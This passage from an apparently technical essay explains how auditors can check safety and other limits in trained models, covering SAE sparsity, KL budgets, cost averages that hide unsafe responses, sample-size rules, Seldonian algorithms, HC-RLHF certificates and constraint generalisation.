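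But a developer can count the active features of an SAE trained with a penalty just as easily. The survey was possible because people reported L0, whichever way they had controlled it. Those numbers were public for years without looking wrong. Only an artificial model with known features exposed the error, and a fixed count would have kept enforcing the wrong L0. In that model, a penalty came close to the right level with many different coefficients, so the resulting L0 was evidence about the data, whereas an L0 imposed by the developer is not.

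The reply is weaker for KL divergence. Everyone can see a budget of 1 nat, but the figure doesn't show that 1% of responses may have changed completely. Lowering the budget doesn't prevent this unless it becomes so small that training can hardly change the model. The developer has to limit something else, or look at the individual log ratios before averaging them. In the example, about ten of every thousand responses would have a log ratio near 95 and the rest would be close to zero. The developer can take the same measurements under a penalty, and with bounded rewards the penalty coefficient would at least have limited the largest ratio.

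## What an auditor can check

Suppose a developer claims to have kept some quantity within a limit, and a regulator, customer or outside researcher wants to verify this. The claim should pass four checks:

1. The developer stated the limit before training.
2. Someone can measure the quantity on the finished model.
3. An outsider who repeats the measurement gets the same value.
4. The result holds on new inputs.

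The training method mainly affects whether there is a stated limit and whether it holds on new inputs.

| Method | Limit stated before training | Result on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Only if the developer records one separately | Needs a test |
| Learned multiplier | Yes, the budget | Needs a test |
| Limit by construction | Yes, a setting such as k | Certain, if the limit applies to every input |
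| Stopping rule | Yes, the threshold | Needs a test |

An auditor can compare any trained model with a threshold, whichever method produced it. In the gate experiments described earlier, one network trained with a fixed penalty had 46.9% of its gates open and would pass a 50% limit, while a constrained network with 50.2% open would narrowly fail.

Ramirez and colleagues say that a constrained formulation makes success auditable. But someone still has to measure whether a model trained with a multiplier stays within its limit, since agents often end up over theirs. The constraint adds a stated limit in the training settings, and a developer who prefers a penalty can provide the same thing by giving an auditor a written limit before training starts.

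### Getting the same value twice

Whether an outsider can reproduce a measurement depends mostly on what is being measured. L0 is the easiest to reproduce, because anyone with the SAE and the language model can count active features on a given text, but rounding differences between operating systems changed some counts in Bal's audit. Reproducing an agent's cost requires the same simulator and enough episodes to average out the noise. Reproducing a harm score requires the developer's cost model or another judge that gives matching scores.

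To check a KL divergence figure, an auditor needs the starting model and the same prompts, and must know whether the figure is per token or per response. Sampling can also mislead. In the earlier example, a model had moved 0.94 nats because 1% of its responses had become harmful. An auditor who sampled 100 responses would have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones, in which case they would measure a divergence of about zero.

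### A safe average with unsafe responses

Suppose a language model's responses have a cost of −1 on 95% of prompts and +19 on the other 5%, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 19 = 0.

The model meets a limit of zero exactly, although one response in twenty is far over it.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average. In one experiment, the initial model's average cost was already under the limit, though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on the average did not make it safer.

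Their method, RePO, penalises the average of max(0, cost), so a very safe response can't cancel an unsafe one. In the example this average is 0.95. Pandit and colleagues average the costs before applying the max, so their rectified penalty would be zero. RePO also raises its penalty coefficient, up to a cap, after every batch that contains an unsafe response, and never lowers it.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost to zero.

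| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Responses GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

All four models had an average cost well below the limit, but nearly a quarter of the responses from the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF exceeded it. RePO produced far fewer responses over the limit, but it didn't achieve its goal of making every response safe.

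The last two columns also show how much a safety figure can depend on which model judges the responses. The cost model that scored responses during training also produced the figures for responses within the limit. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, but on a different mix of prompts, so the two models' ratings may differ less than the table suggests.

Other researchers have also moved away from limits on the average. *SteinGate* (2026), on simulated robots, reports the share of episodes that stayed within the cost limit over the last 20% of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that RAD, a 2026 successor to Safe RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs.

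### How many tests are enough

An auditor who wants to know how often a model breaks a limit has to test a sample. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an auditor sees no violations in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

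If 5% of a model's responses are unsafe, a test with 20 prompts will miss the problem 36% of the time. A test with 60 prompts will miss it slightly less than 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. If a safety classifier catches only half of a language model's violations, for example, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

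The rule assumes one test of one model. Suppose a developer replaces each model that fails and tests the next one on fresh prompts. If every model has a violation rate of 3/n, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. So an auditor needs to know how many models the developer tested, not only the result for the one that passed. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the developer can fit the model to them.

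### Building the test into training

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make a statistical test part of the training algorithm. The user chooses a measure of bad behaviour, g, which is acceptable at or below zero, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the data. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

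1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on the first part, aiming for one that will pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise report "no solution found".

The guarantee comes from the test on fresh data, so it doesn't matter how the developer trained the candidate. A model trained with a fixed penalty would have the same guarantee if it passed the same test.

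Thomas and colleagues used Seldonian algorithms to predict the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from their entrance exams. Standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In a separate test with five definitions of fairness, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

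Researchers also simulated an insulin calculator for people with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm penalised low blood sugar in its reward, but it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.5%. The standard algorithm also lacked the Seldonian algorithm's safety test, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties caused its failures.

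*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one somebody else trained. An auditor can still apply the test in step 3 to an existing model and get a pass or a fail, but the test doesn't fix a model that fails.

### High-confidence limits for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this approach to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model with a Lagrange multiplier and then tests its average cost on prompts kept out of training. The upper bound on the average is

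measured average + t · s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of test responses and t depends on δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28. In the example with costs of −1 and +19, s is about 4.36, so with 1,000 responses the measured average must be about −0.18 or lower to pass a limit of zero.

The method provably returns a model that exceeds the limit with probability at most δ if the test samples are independent, their average follows a normal distribution, and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

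The normal distribution is a poor approximation when harm is rare and the sample is small. Suppose the harmful 5% of responses have a cost of 21 instead of 19, so the true average is 0.1 and the model should fail. With only 20 test responses, there is a 36% chance that all of them have a cost of −1. The measured spread is then zero, the upper bound is −1, and the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It doesn't require a normal distribution, but the costs must be bounded, and the upper bound it gives is usually looser.

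In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1, every model passed the safety test and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. By the 3/n rule, 30 trials are barely enough to support a failure rate of at most 10%. The trials also resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent.

Chittepu and colleagues then tried stricter limits on a Llama model, with one run for each. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The safety test as printed compares the upper bound with zero instead of the chosen limit. This makes no difference when the limit is zero, but with a limit of −9 the test would pass a model with an average cost of −5.

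The certificate also covers only the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels used in Safe RLHF, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Under the framework of Thomas and colleagues, a developer could address both problems by defining g as the share of test responses that people label unsafe minus the share allowed.

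Latham and Moharrami state similar limits on their own guarantee for constrained RLHF. They say it applies to an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, and doesn't cover individual prompts, individual responses or changes in what users ask.

### Why limits met in training fail on new data

Training searches for a model that meets the limit on a particular dataset, and some models do so by luck. Suppose the limit on errors is 4% and a model's true error rate is 5%. On 1,000 examples, it has about an 8% chance of appearing to meet the limit. Among 50 such models whose measured errors varied independently, at least one would almost certainly appear to meet it, and training a large neural network searches over far more than 50 possible models.

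Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, say that developers should expect slight constraint violations on new data, even when it comes from the same source. They propose training the model on one dataset and setting the multipliers on another. The second dataset then influences the model only through a few numbers, which leaves little room for overfitting.

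For one version of this method, they prove that the gap between the violation on the second dataset and the true violation is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

B · √((m · ln(10A/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)).

Here m is the number of constraints, n is the size of the second dataset, B is the range of the constrained quantity, A is a bound on the size of the losses and ε is the precision of the optimisation. The size of the neural network doesn't appear in the bound. With A and B equal to 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points for one constraint and 7.6 for sixteen.

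They tested simpler versions of the method without this guarantee. One task was to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The share of positive predictions for each of four groups had to be at least 80% of the overall share. The table gives averages over 100 runs for one of their algorithms.

| Training | Largest violation in training | Largest violation on test data | Test error |
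|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.077 | 0.075 | 15.6% |
| Constraint, one dataset | 0 | 0.011 | 15.6% |
| Constraint, two datasets | 0 | 0.005 | 16.9% |

The constraint removed most of the unfairness on new data. Using a second dataset roughly halved the remaining violation but raised the error rate by 1.3 percentage points, partly because the model had half as much data to learn from. The two-dataset method also reduced violations on two of the other three tasks.

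Violations can be much larger on test data than in training when a constraint covers a small group. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports an experiment on matching business records with 16 regional constraints, some based on very little data. Violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 on test data. With larger datasets, the training and test results were much closer.

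Fixed penalties have the same weakness. Thomas and colleagues warn that a model trained with a penalty on a small dataset can have zero measured bias and still be heavily biased on new data.

The theory guarantees only approximate success, so a model that satisfies it can still slightly exceed a limit and fail a strict audit. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) defines a problem as learnable if, with enough data, training is very likely to find a model that is close to the best available and close to meeting every limit. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that the true excess over each limit is at most an amount that depends on the sample size and the required confidence. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) applies the idea to limits on individual inputs and requires the model to meet them on all but a small share of inputs.

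### Leaving a margin

Training with a tighter limit than the real one leaves room for measurement error. If the true value may be up to 0.02 higher than the measured one, a developer who needs to stay under 0.10 can train with a limit of 0.08.

HC-RLHF builds in a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. During training, the average cost plus K times the standard deviation must be within the limit, where

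K = 4t / √(batch size) + 2t / √(number of test prompts).

With an invented batch size of 64, a standard deviation of 5 and 4,000 test prompts, the training margin is about 3.4, while the final test needs only about 0.1. The extra margin allows for the many noisy measurements during training. It may also explain why HC-RLHF met the two strictest limits and Safe RLHF did not. Safe RLHF might have met them too if it had been trained with a tighter limit.

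Chittepu and colleagues tuned the size of the margin, choosing 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. But a poor choice can't invalidate the certificate, because the model still has to pass the final test.

A margin for sampling error doesn't protect against a change in users' behaviour. If the share of prompts that lead to a cost of 19 rises from 5% to 10%, the average cost in the earlier example goes from 0 to 1. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if people reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

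### What developers need to disclose

To carry out all four checks, an outside auditor needs the limit, proof of when the developer set it, the measured value with its margin of error, a way to draw fresh test inputs, and access to the model and any scoring model. The auditor doesn't need the penalty coefficient, though it helps someone repeat the training.

Research papers often include many of these details. Ziegler and colleagues reported their KL coefficients and targets, and Dai and colleagues reported their cost limits and released a cost model. But a paper published after training can't prove that the researchers chose the limit beforehand. These papers also describe experimental models, so they don't show whether companies publish the same figures for commercial models.

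Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features to flag transcripts during training. Outsiders can learn from this what the developer looked for, but they would also need a limit and a measured value to check whether a quantity stayed within bounds. An auditor with access to the model can choose their own threshold and new test prompts, and so rely less on the developer's account.
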